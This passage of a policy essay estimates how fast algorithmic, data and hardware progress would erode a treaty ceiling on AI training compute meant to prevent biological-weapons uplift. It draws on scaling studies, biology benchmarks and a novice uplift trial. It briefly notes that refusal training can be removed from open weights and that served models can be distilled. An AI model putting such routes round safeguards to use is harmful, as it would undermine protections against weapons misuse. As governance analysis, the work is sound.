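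When the estimate is extended to about 10^23 FLOP, the total gain over an LSTM exceeds 20,000-fold. That total includes a factor of 2, taken from other papers, for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Most of the rest comes from the Transformer, and a factor of nearly 10 comes from a correction known as Chinchilla scaling. Guidance from 2020 was to spend most of any extra compute on more parameters, but in 2022 researchers found that parameters and training data should grow in equal proportion. The gain from this correction also depends on scale, because the two approaches perform about equally well near 10^20 FLOP and differ only in larger runs.

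A revision of the paper has the same pattern but puts the gain at the smallest scale at 7.9 instead of 6.3, and the total gain by 2023 at 3,360 instead of 6,930.

### What a steeper line does to a falling requirement

The two measured points imply that the Transformer's gain grows roughly as compute to the power 0.4. The fitted exponents give nearly the same answer, since 0.093 / 0.067 − 1 is 0.39. The gain is therefore about 7 times smaller for a run 100 times smaller. If it is 20,000 at 10^23 FLOP, it is about 3,000 at 10^21 and still more than 1,000 for the single A100 running for a week. Small runs have benefited a great deal from the Transformer, though less than large ones.

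Everyone already uses Transformers, however, so that saving has already been made. A ceiling has to account for future innovations, and scale-dependence could considerably slow the fall in compute requirements. Suppose the requirement is 10^25 FLOP, and an innovation whose gain grows with compute at the Transformer's rate cuts it to 10^24. A second innovation of the same kind would save less, because it would start from a lower requirement, and would divide that requirement by only about 5. A third would divide it by about 3 and a fourth by a little over 2. Together, the four would cut the requirement by a factor of about 400, whereas four innovations that each saved the same factor of 10 at every scale would cut it by a factor of 10,000. No number of further scale-dependent innovations of this kind would bring the requirement below about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, because they save nothing at that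 scale.

The example exaggerates the effect if future innovations start saving compute at a much smaller scale. On the fitted curves, the Transformer overtakes the LSTM at around 10^13 FLOP, far below the size of any training run that matters here. Chinchilla scaling is a more reassuring precedent for a treaty, because its gain disappears as runs shrink to about the scale that ordinary hardware can handle.

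Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, makes a similar comparison with the historical figures. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP from 2017 to 2025, efficiency would have improved 155-fold, compared with 21,400-fold for runs that grew with the frontier. It would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, or grown by a factor of 1.9 a year instead of 3.5. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the Transformer, without which the rate at small scale would have been far lower.

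Forethought concludes that a hard limit on the size of training runs would work better than people had assumed, and that research would need less restriction. MIRI's draft agreement, for example, had justified such restrictions with the familiar factor of 3 a year. The conclusion seems right in direction, but it applies less to a weapons ceiling than to a general one. A requirement that falls by a factor of 1.9 a year still falls tenfold in under four years. The first reductions would also come at 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, where scale-dependent gains are still large.

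Scale-dependence also weakens some of the earlier estimates more than others. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes imagines a world in which developers adopt the Transformer in 2018 and afterwards only make it bigger. If its advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold as a result, a study that assumed a constant slope would report ten times more algorithmic progress in years when nobody had invented anything. This is a serious problem for an estimate that covers 2012 to 2023. It matters much less for Scher's comparisons, in which one recent Transformer matches another's score with less compute. Those savings are real at the scale where he observed them, but they may not hold at smaller scales.

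### How far to trust the extrapolation

The figure of 20,000 comes from extending a trend across five powers of ten, from experiments that took three days on eight chips, so small changes in the exponents affect it greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the curves to the errors measured at 10^16 FLOP, the total for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860. They add that better settings might have improved the LSTM, because hardly anyone has studied how to scale one. Earlier studies mostly found that design changes don't change the slope, although one study of speech models also found a steeper slope for Transformers.

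In his review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho calls the extrapolation heroic and is reluctant to rely heavily on one paper. He also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if the savings depend on scale. The experiments leave out post-training and do not test the effect of training data.

Other work supports the finding that the slope can change. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes a 7.4-billion-parameter model, made deeper during training, that matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks while using roughly 20 times less compute. The efficiency gain from this method grew with scale. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts models also grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain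 at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP, so the factor of 2 in the Gundlach total may be too low. The disagreement between the two estimates also shows how uncertain these curves are.

The savings from the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models may also depend on scale. A model has to solve a problem occasionally before training can reinforce its successes, and small models seem to stop improving much earlier than large ones. Forethought thinks this makes scale-dependence likely but says there is no conclusive evidence.

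Some innovations speed up small runs more than large ones. Wen, Hall and Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. The best new ones were 1.4 times as fast as the standard optimiser for models with 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. A follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), describes a variant that keeps a 20 to 30% advantage at 1.2 billion parameters, and the advantage grows in longer runs. The first result suggests that better optimisers help small developers most, but the later variant puts that in doubt.

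In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) reports that three widely used improvements together gave about a 3.5-fold gain even on a model with only 165 million parameters. He puts the gains from innovations that need large amounts of compute at 10- to 50-fold. He warns that the smaller savings make regulatory thresholds harder to define, because capabilities can improve below the chosen level. The 3.5-fold figure may overstate the reduction in FLOP, because one of the three improvements is FlashAttention, which according to Gundlach and colleagues saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations.

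Byrnes uses the Gundlach results to estimate progress in core learning algorithms. Apart from the Transformer, he thinks improvements to these algorithms have saved less than a factor of 10 in compute since 2018, or about 30% a year. He allows a factor of 2 or 3 for mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5 for the minor improvements in the Gundlach experiments, and 2 for tricks those experiments did not cover. Besides chip engineering and post-training, he points to better training data, including the outputs of stronger models, and to methods that let a model handle long texts without running out of memory. He cannot estimate the value of those methods.

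He wrote the essay quickly and says he has no experience training language models. Readers' comments led him to raise his estimate for core algorithms from a factor of 3–5 to about 10. If he is nonetheless right, core algorithms alone would lower the compute requirement tenfold only about once every nine years. Any faster fall would have to come from other sources, mainly data.

### Better data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data explains most of the improvement. His best example is Qwen3, whose design and training set-up he considers practically identical to those of Llama 2, a much weaker model from 2023. Developers have moved from barely sorted web pages to text they select or generate for the tasks they care about, and they pay experts to write questions and worked answers. The two largest suppliers of such material, Scale AI and Surge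 AI, each had revenue of about a billion dollars. Millidge concedes he offers no detailed evidence. He proposes to settle the question by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

Dwarkesh Patel published a small version of that experiment, *pretraining progress is mostly data*, in September 2026. The researchers combined a publicly documented training recipe from each of several years between 2019 and 2025 with public data sets from the same period, and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data gave a 12-fold gain and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Because the two gains overlapped, the combined gain was about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year, rather than the 44-fold that multiplying them would give.

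This is probably the most useful measurement for ordinary hardware, since a single A100 at full rated speed performs 10^19 FLOP in about nine hours. At a factor of 1.57 a year, the compute requirement takes about five years to fall tenfold. But the experiment left out synthetic data (training text that models generate), material written by paid experts and all post-training. The true rate for small runs is therefore probably higher, though nobody has measured by how much.

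Data filtering seems to help small training runs more than large ones. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers trained models on the top 3%, 10% or 30% of a data set, or on all of it. The strictest filter worked best with little compute, but looser filters overtook it as compute grew. Mohri (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that with enough compute, no filter worked best. A large model can learn something useful from poor text, while a small one has little capacity to spare for it. This is a problem for a falling ceiling, because the savings from filtering would persist, and might grow, as the limit came down.

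Data can also change how fast error falls with extra compute. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes models trained on data that researchers had filtered to remove material on a chosen subject. As compute increased, these models' error on that subject fell more slowly than that of models trained on the full data. Presumably the reverse also holds, and adding good material on a subject helps large runs more than small ones. If so, the effect of better data on small runs depends on whether a developer removes bad text or adds missing text.

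Ho finds both explanations plausible but doubts that either is sufficient. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would have risen about a millionfold in that time, which seems far more than the differences in their algorithms could explain. Better data could account for part of the gain, but some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress.

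### Distillation and the supply of teachers

Distillation can save more compute than any other data method. Ho's example is DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. The 3% covers only the student's training, so part of the apparent saving of more than thirtyfold is compute that somebody had already used to train the teacher.

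In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. They found that distillation beats ordinary training only when both the student's compute stays below a level that rises with the student's size and the teacher already exists or has another use. A developer who needs one small model and has no teacher would do better to train it directly. A stronger teacher does not always help, because a weak student may be unable to imitate it.

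The savings extend to post-training. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) states that distilling the smaller Qwen3 models from larger ones took a tenth of the chip time of the full four-stage process. However, the most efficient methods need more than a teacher's written answers. In on-policy distillation, the teacher assesses the student's own attempts during training. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), a report on a small model for school mathematics, explains that only someone who holds the teacher's parameters can do this, and that running DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher would take at least one additional eight-chip server. The developers instead used reinforcement learning on a single such server for about $26,000, so some cheap post-training needs no stronger model.

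How much distillation lowers the compute requirement under a ceiling depends on the models that exist when the ceiling takes effect. If none has reached the target level, developers have no teacher at that level, and a worldwide ceiling would prevent them from training one with a large run. They could still distill weaker models using little compute, and the resulting copies might serve as starting points for further training. Busbridge and colleagues also found that a student sometimes outperforms its teacher, at least at predicting text, so the lack of a teacher at the target level isn't complete protection. But the requirement would probably fall more slowly than the figures from recent years suggest, because developers achieved part of that fall by distilling ever-larger models.

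If a company offers a model above the target level only as an online service, users could still collect the model's answers and train a small model on them. The company can refuse dangerous requests, watch for bulk collection or withdraw the service. Once it has published the parameters, it can do none of these things, and anyone able to run the model can use it to train smaller ones that need only cheaper machines. A ceiling would therefore slow the fall in the compute requirement more if it took effect before anyone published such a model.

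## Whether biological and chemical capability gets cheaper at the same rate

Estimates of how fast compute requirements are falling come almost entirely from general tests, and the rate for biology and chemistry could differ. In his review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho wonders whether models are improving fastest at whatever is easiest to measure. He guesses that this should make people only slightly more sceptical of estimates of a fast decline, because models carry some of their skill over to other tasks, but he cannot quantify this.

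### Three candidate target levels

The answer depends on what the drafters pick as the target level. They have at least three candidates:

- recalled facts, where the model can state specialised knowledge from memory
- troubleshooting skill, where it can work out on paper why a laboratory procedure failed and what to change
- measured uplift, where people with the model succeed at laboratory work more often than similar people without it

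The ceiling is meant to prevent uplift, but factual knowledge and troubleshooting ability are often measured as substitutes because they are easier to test. Anyone with access to a model can give it a written test, while an uplift trial takes dozens of people and months of laboratory time. However, a model can answer factual questions correctly without being able to diagnose a failed experiment, and a user may be unable to act on a correct diagnosis. The compute required may therefore differ for factual knowledge, troubleshooting and uplift, and so may the rate at which it falls.

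### The room that facts take up

One reason to expect slower progress in biology is that much of the subject consists of facts. A model can apply the same reasoning skill to many problems, and developers keep finding ways to fit that skill into smaller models. But a model has to store facts that it can't work out by reasoning, such as the year a particular bridge opened, and its size limits how many it can store.

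Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge a language model can store. They invented up to 20 million people, generated biographies with random birthdays, universities and employers, and trained models on the text. Because the facts were random, the researchers could calculate how many bits a model must hold to reproduce them. A fully trained model stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever its size or shape. This required each fact to appear about 1,000 times during training. With 100 appearances, the model stored only 1 bit per parameter. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits after training did not reduce the amount stored. An 8-bit parameter can't hold more than 8 bits of knowledge, so at that precision no future method could store more than four times as much.

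Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, looked for the same limit in models that people actually use. The test has 1,400 questions about increasingly obscure facts, such as the founding years of minor institutions and the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Li compared 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Larger models knew more, but newer models knew hardly more than older ones of the same size. Accuracy rose by 0.149 for each tenfold increase in parameters and by only 0.0013 for each month of later release. The number of parameters needed for a fixed score therefore fell each year by a factor of

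10^(12 × 0.0013 / 0.149) ≈ 1.3

Allowing for statistical error in the monthly figure, the range is 0.9 to 1.8, so there may have been no fall. For general ability, Li cites a trend in which the number of parameters needed halves every three and a half months, which is a fall by a factor of about 11 a year. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics, rose by about 2 percentage points a month at a fixed model size.

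The study is a preprint by one person at a company, and its questions are not about biology. It gives no credit when a model refuses to answer, so its scores understate the knowledge of models that often refuse. But the ten models for which Li found scores on SimpleQA, a separate factual test, show the same flat trend.

A ceiling limits FLOP, though, and Li measured parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, training compute depends on the parameters used for each token, while Li found that factual recall depends on the total. Allen-Zhu and Li tested such a model with 32 experts. It used only 8.8% of its parameters at a time, but its storage capacity per parameter was just 1.3 times lower than an ordinary model's. It therefore held about nine times as much per unit of compute as an ordinary model trained on the same number of tokens. Developers who adopted this design have reduced the compute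 needed to store facts without storing more in each parameter. But developers also now train small models for longer, so a newer model may have used more compute than an older one of the same size without knowing more obscure facts. Nobody seems to have measured the net effect.

### Small bodies of knowledge and outside sources

The facts relevant to a weapon are a tiny fraction of those in a general-purpose model. The storage results give a rough idea of how little compute a small body of facts would need. Suppose there are *F* facts, each carrying *b* bits and taking *w* tokens to state. At 2 bits per parameter, the model needs *F* × *b* / 2 parameters. At 1,000 appearances per fact, it needs 1,000 × *F* × *w* training tokens. From the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token,

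C = 6 × (F × b / 2) × (1,000 × F × w) = 3,000 × b × w × F²

The compute needed to train a model to store facts rises with the square of the number of facts, so a body of knowledge one hundredth the size needs one ten-thousandth of the compute. If each fact carries 10 bits and takes 10 tokens, a model trained for a week on a single A100 chip at full rated speed could store about 25 million facts. This figure is idealised, and a model that small, with about 126 million parameters, could recite facts but do little with them. For a narrow subject, then, the lower limit on compute comes from the reasoning and language skills that make the facts useful, and the compute needed for those skills has been falling.

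Careful selection of training text also helps. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk and showed each useful fact 100 times, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Labelling the useful text with its source reduced the loss to a factor of 2. A developer building a model for one subject could leave out most of the junk.

Real models also recall common subjects better than rare ones. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references existed. The topics ranged from fields with millions of publications to some with fewer than 50. In three of the four model families compared by size, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the quality score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.22 to 0.24. A tenfold increase in the number of publications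 on a topic raised it by about 0.08. At those rates, a topic would need about 600 times as many publications to offset a tenfold reduction in model size.

That comparison probably understates what a determined developer could do. Smith and colleagues point out that additional papers on a topic mostly introduce new facts instead of repeating old ones. Someone preparing a training set, however, can repeat the same facts in different words as often as necessary.

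Models also store facts that they often fail to recall. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), leading models had stored 95 to 98% of the facts in a test but failed to recall 26 to 34% of them when asked directly. Reasoning before answering cut the failures to 11 or 12%. In *Thinking to Recall* (2026), reasoning helped as much with simple questions as with those that required several steps, mainly because recalling related facts led the models to the right one. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning can make this recall reliable by rewarding correct answers that the model already gives occasionally, without adding new knowledge. Post-training can therefore improve factual answers without more parameters. Li found that reasoning added 2.3 points on average and almost nothing on the hardest questions, so the gain may be small for very obscure facts.

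A model can also look facts up. Smith and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' memory was reliable only for well-known subjects, and search was necessary for the rest. A limit on training compute doesn't restrict search engines or downloaded papers. Lookup supplies only what somebody has published, and the user or the model still has to know what to search for and recognise a bad source. Recalled facts are still a poor choice of target level, because people can obtain most of them without training anything. This is true even though the compute needed to train a model to recall them may fall more slowly than the compute needed for any other capability.

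### Biology tests and the compute behind them

Researchers could in principle estimate how much training compute troubleshooting skill requires by giving the same test to enough models of known training compute and fitting a trend line to the scores. Suitable tests include the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems in virology, and LAB-Bench, which covers short research tasks in biology. WMDP, which consists of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, is closer to a test of facts. Nobody appears to have published such a trend for any of the three.

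Companies rarely disclose how much compute their strongest models took to train, and the tests change. Language models outperformed 94% of virology experts on an earlier version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Its developers released a new version in July 2026, and scores from the two versions are not comparable.

The best like-for-like evidence comes from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The company tested its open-weight model, Beam, and twelve other open-weight models under the same conditions, running each test three times. On three of the four written biology tests, each question lists several statements, and a model scores only if it picks all the correct statements and no others. On the fourth, World-Class Biology, a panel of three other models grades free-form answers. The human figures are experts' average or median scores, or levels slightly above them, and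 on some tests the experts answered only questions from their own fields.

| Test | Subject | Questions | Human reference | Beam | Best of the 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory biology | 200 | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | Advanced research problems | 96 | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text-only questions | Virology methods and troubleshooting | 107 | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% |
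| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with human pathogens | 100 | 31% | 61% | 61% |

Beam has 501 billion parameters, uses 23.4 billion of them for each token, and was pre-trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. By late 2026, that much pre-training was enough for a model to more than double the experts' score on a written virology test. This is an upper limit, and the amount needed may be much lower. On the test about human pathogens, even the weakest of the thirteen models scored 48.3%, well above the experts.

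Pre-training was probably the smaller part of Beam's total training compute. Reflection AI followed it with four weeks of reinforcement learning on 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are several generations newer than the A100. If each chip averaged only an A100's rated speed, that stage took about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the pre-training. It is unclear how much this stage contributed to the biology scores, since the company aimed it mainly at coding, reasoning and tool use. But a treaty that counted only pre-training would leave out the reinforcement learning compute when classifying Beam.

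A few pairs of models allow a rough comparison over time. One is DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was available by June 2026 and has 1.6 trillion parameters, and Beam, which came out some months later with less than a third as many. The two tied on the virology test and scored within half a point on World-Class Biology. On Li's test of obscure facts, accuracy rises by about 16 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. If the biology scores depended on stored facts in the same way, DeepSeek's model should have been about 8 points ahead. Troubleshooting skill may therefore behave more like reasoning than factual recall, which would suggest that the compute it requires falls at roughly the general rate.

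In other pairs, the newer model did no better. Kimi K2.6 and its successor Kimi K3 both scored 50.5% on the virology questions, although K3 had the highest score on two of the other tests. GLM-5.2 came first in virology with 56.4%, and the newer GLM-5.3 scored below 52%. With only 107 questions, chance alone could shift a score by about 5 points, so these pairs can't establish a rate of improvement or decline.

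The ranking of models also changed from test to test. Beam came first on human pathogens, joint third in virology, eighth in general molecular biology, and eleventh on two longer tasks in which models worked with DNA sequences on a computer. A treaty that defined its target level only as "biological capability" would be consistent with several different compute requirements, so the drafters would have to name the test.

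Refusals complicate the measurement further, because three of these four tests treat a refusal as a wrong answer. In Li's study, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points below its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On one set of fairly obscure questions, it refused 85% of the time, compared with 15% for its predecessor. Li thinks most of the gap comes from refusals rather than missing knowledge. Anyone who holds a model's parameters can train it to stop refusing, so a ceiling has to be based on what the model could do without its refusals. Scores that count refusals as wrong answers understate the capability reached with a given amount of compute, which makes the compute requirement look higher than it is.

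There is even less evidence on chemistry. GPQA Diamond and WMDP include chemistry questions, but they are multiple-choice tests, and none of the laboratory-style tests in the table covers chemistry.

The 2-point monthly rise on GPQA Diamond is the closest thing to a trend in scientific ability. But the benchmark covers physics as well as biology and chemistry, and it is popular enough that developers may train for it. Li's figure again holds parameters constant instead of FLOP. A drafter who chose troubleshooting skill as the target would have little better evidence than the general estimate that compute requirements fall by a factor of 3 to 20 a year. The biology scores don't rule out that range, and the evidence for a much slower fall concerns knowledge of obscure facts.

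### What happens in a laboratory

The most direct evidence on uplift comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Half could use only the internet. The others also had the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and attempted five standard laboratory tasks that together stand in for producing a virus. They received safety training and some practice with language models, but no instructions for the tasks.

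The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks, which 5.2% of the language-model group and 6.6% of the internet group did, a difference well within chance. No single task showed a statistically significant difference, although 68.8% of the model group succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the internet group, and did so about six days sooner. The model group also got further overall, with more people completing each of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked except one.

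Because so few people finished, the team combined the results from all five tasks after the trial. They estimated that language models made success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The estimate is compatible with no benefit, but a very large benefit is unlikely for these users and models. The intermediate steps and the cell-growing task suggest the benefit was real but small.

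Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their high scores on the Virology Capabilities Test and similar tests. Before the trial, specialists and experienced forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models to complete the core tasks. Both estimates were too high, and the expected advantage did not appear. The researchers give several reasons why strong test scores may not turn into results. Experts write the questions in technical language and can spot a wrong answer, while a novice may not know what to ask or whether to believe the reply. Some skills are easier to show than to describe, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models also often recommended the wrong materials on a task that required exact choices, so although participants with models placed their first orders sooner than the internet group, they got them right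 no more often.

The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. If language models had truly doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. The authors warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, since the models and people's skill in using them have improved.

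In a later and much smaller exercise, done only on paper, Reflection AI gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to write a plan for a laboratory procedure with a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and an expert marked the plans against 14 criteria. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. One of the other two Kimi K3 users earned about 85% of that group's total score. The company concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. However, everyone in the exercise had a model, so it could not measure the difference a model makes. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises comparing any increase in risk with a suitable baseline. Beam also refuses many dangerous requests, which may account for part of its group's result. Still, this is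 another case in which models far outscored experts on written tests, but most novices using them produced nothing useful.

Developers have had to make decisions without waiting for such trials. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Drafters might treat these models as being at the target level and base a ceiling on their training compute, but the companies have not published that figure. Li's method can estimate a closed model's parameter count to within about a factor of 3 in either direction, but calculating training compute also requires the number of training tokens. Failing to rule out uplift is also weaker evidence than finding it, and in the 2025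 trial, the group using leading language models from the same period did little better than the internet group.

So we can't yet determine how much training compute a model needs to provide uplift. Hong and colleagues let participants switch freely between models from three companies and added new ones during the trial. This was sensible for their purpose, but it means the result can't be tied to a particular amount of compute. Measuring the requirement would take separate trials of several models with known training compute, and measuring how fast it falls would mean repeating those trials over the years. With completion rates of around 6%, each trial would need many more than 153 people to detect even a doubling of the odds.

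The compute needed for a given level of uplift may also fall at a different rate from the compute needed for a given test score. If novices fail mainly because they lack manual skill, a better model will help little until it can watch them work and correct them. If they fail because they ask poor questions, practice and better software could raise an existing model's uplift to the target level without any more training compute.

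### Specialised biological models

Some models are trained on DNA, proteins or chemical structures instead of ordinary text. They predict what a molecule will do or propose new ones, and they need far less training compute than leading language models. President Biden's executive order set a separate threshold for such models of 10^23 FLOP, which a hundred A100 chips at full rated speed would reach in a little over five weeks.

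The general estimates of software progress are weak evidence about biological models. Much of the recent improvement in language models came from better text, distillation and training on questions with checkable answers. For a biological model, the data often come from laboratory measurements, and the final check on a proposed molecule is another experiment. Progress may therefore depend on how quickly laboratories produce data. It could be slower than for language models, or faster whenever a large new data set appears. There seems to be no published estimate of the factor by which these models' compute requirements fall each year.

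The danger from these models is limited mostly by the skill needed to use them. A novice would struggle even to phrase the problem, let alone judge, as a specialist can, which of a model's proposals are worth pursuing. Raman and colleagues warn that people who focus on the most advanced general models can overlook what those models might do in combination with smaller specialised tools. A language model could run such a tool for the user, interpret the output and suggest the next step. The compute needed for the combination would then depend mainly on the language model's ability to use software, a general skill whose compute requirement probably falls at the general rate.

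Hong and colleagues note that since their trial, developers have released biology systems that make fewer mistakes in analysing sequences and writing protocols, tasks at which the participants' models often failed. Such systems may increase uplift without a larger language model. A ceiling on the largest training run would not prevent anyone from building them.

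## How low the ceiling would have to go, and how soon

Nobody has measured how much training compute a model needs before it gives uplift, so a timetable for the ceiling has to start from an assumed figure. The rest is arithmetic. Let *R* be the compute requirement on the day a model first reaches the target level, and *a* the annual reduction factor, as before. Let *F* be the floor, meaning the largest amount of training compute that people can use without anyone being able to stop them. The requirement reaches the floor after *t* years, where

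t = ln(R / F) / ln a

The parties can enforce a ceiling below the requirement only until then, though they can still write a lower number into the treaty afterwards.

The table uses illustrative values of 10^25 FLOP for *R* and 10^22 for *F*, and shows when the requirement falls past each power of ten. The ceiling would have to be below each of those levels by the date shown.

| Annual reduction factor | Years to 10^24 FLOP | Years to 10^23 FLOP | Years to 10^22 FLOP |
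|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

At factors of 3 to 20, the range that seems defensible for general capability, an enforceable ceiling would last between 2.3 and 6.3 years.

The starting figure of 10^25 FLOP is an assumption. Reflection AI probably used about that much on Beam, counting reinforcement learning, and judged that the model gave novices no material uplift. If the requirement were 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling would fail a year earlier if requirements fell by a factor of 10 each year, and more than three years earlier if they fell by a factor of 2. If it were 10^26 FLOP, the ceiling would last longer by the same amounts.

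The count starts when a model first reaches the target level, because the published rates mostly measure how fast developers catch up with an existing model. That may already have happened. If one of the models that companies released with extra safeguards in 2025 had reached the target level by the middle of that year, and took 10^25 FLOP to train, a tenfold fall each year would have brought the requirement down to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP by October 2026. If no model has reached the level when the treaty takes effect, developers will have nothing to imitate, and the count may start years later.

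The formula also assumes a constant rate. If the savings depend on scale, the requirement falls more slowly as training runs get smaller, and all the times in the table get longer. Suppose the requirement falls from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP by a factor of 10 a year, then to 10^23 by a factor of 3 a year, and then to 10^22 by a factor of 1.57 a year, the rate that Dwarkesh Patel's experiment found in very small runs. The three stages would take 1, 2.1 and 5.1 years, a little over 8 years in total, compared with 3 years at a constant factor of 10 a year.

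### What ordinary machines can do in a year

The floor depends on which machines go uninspected and how long their owners are willing to run them. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, is a common yardstick. The MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), rates it at 989 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit calculations. The table below assumes, as round figures for illustration, that chips average 40% of their rated speed during training and that a top consumer graphics card is a fifth as fast as an H100. The last two columns show how long a requirement that starts at 10^25 FLOP would take to fall to what the machines could do in a year.

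| Hardware | Training compute in a year (FLOP) | Years at a factor of 3 | Years at a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One consumer graphics card | 2.5 × 10^21 | 7.5 | 3.6 |
| One H100 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| 16 H100s | 2.0 × 10^23 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 100 H100s | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 H100s | 1.2 × 10^25 | 0 | 0 |

One H100 would take about ten months to perform the illustrative floor of 10^22 FLOP, and one consumer card would take about four years. If inspectors could control hardware down to a single consumer card, rather than only down to 16 H100s, a ceiling would stay enforceable about four years longer with compute requirements falling by a factor of 3 each year, or two years longer with a factor of 10. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could train the dangerous model from the start, before requirements fall at all.

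MIRI's draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, partly because they are so slow. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to perform 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers and run at half their rated speed, which they describe as realistic but optimistic. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so their estimate is almost exactly the time a 16-bit run would take at full rated speed. At half the rated speed, a 16-bit run would take four years, and at 40% it would take five.

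Few people would start a run that long while software is still improving. If the requirement falls by a factor of 3 a year, someone who waits a year before using the 16 chips needs only a third of the compute. On MIRI's assumptions about speed, they would finish after 608 days, including the wait, instead of 730. If the requirement falls by a factor of *a* each year, the run length that gives the earliest finish is 1 / ln *a* years, which is 11 months at a factor of 3 and 5 months at a factor of 10. Allowing a year for training on ordinary hardware is therefore generous. The finished model would appear up to a year after the dates in the table.

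### Faster chips for the same money

A fixed budget also buys more computing power each year. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) uses an Epoch AI estimate that the speed of AI chips per dollar rises by a factor of 1.37 a year. Scher and Thiergart used about 1.3 in 2024. If the floor is whatever a given sum of money can buy, it rises while the requirement falls, and the time left becomes

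t = ln(R / F) / (ln a + ln h)

where *h* is the annual improvement in hardware. With *h* at 1.37, the time for a thousandfold gap to close drops from 10.0 to 6.9 years at a software factor of 2, from 6.3 to 4.9 at a factor of 3, and from 3.0 to 2.6 at a factor of 10. Better hardware makes the most difference when software improves slowly. If software progress stopped altogether, hardware alone would close the gap in about 22 years. These figures are for AI chips, and consumer cards may improve at a different pace.

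Cheaper chips also weaken limits that count computing power instead of money. Scher and colleagues set their limit at 16 H100s partly because few individuals own that much hardware, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. At the current rate of improvement, the same computing power would cost about $100,000 in 2030 and a little over $20,000 in 2035. By then an inspectorate would have to track many more owners, even if the limit stayed the same.

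### Enforcement at each step down

Barnett points out that lowering the written ceiling restrains only monitored data centres. To stop small clusters from training a dangerous model, the parties would also have to extend monitoring to smaller clusters each time the compute requirement fell.

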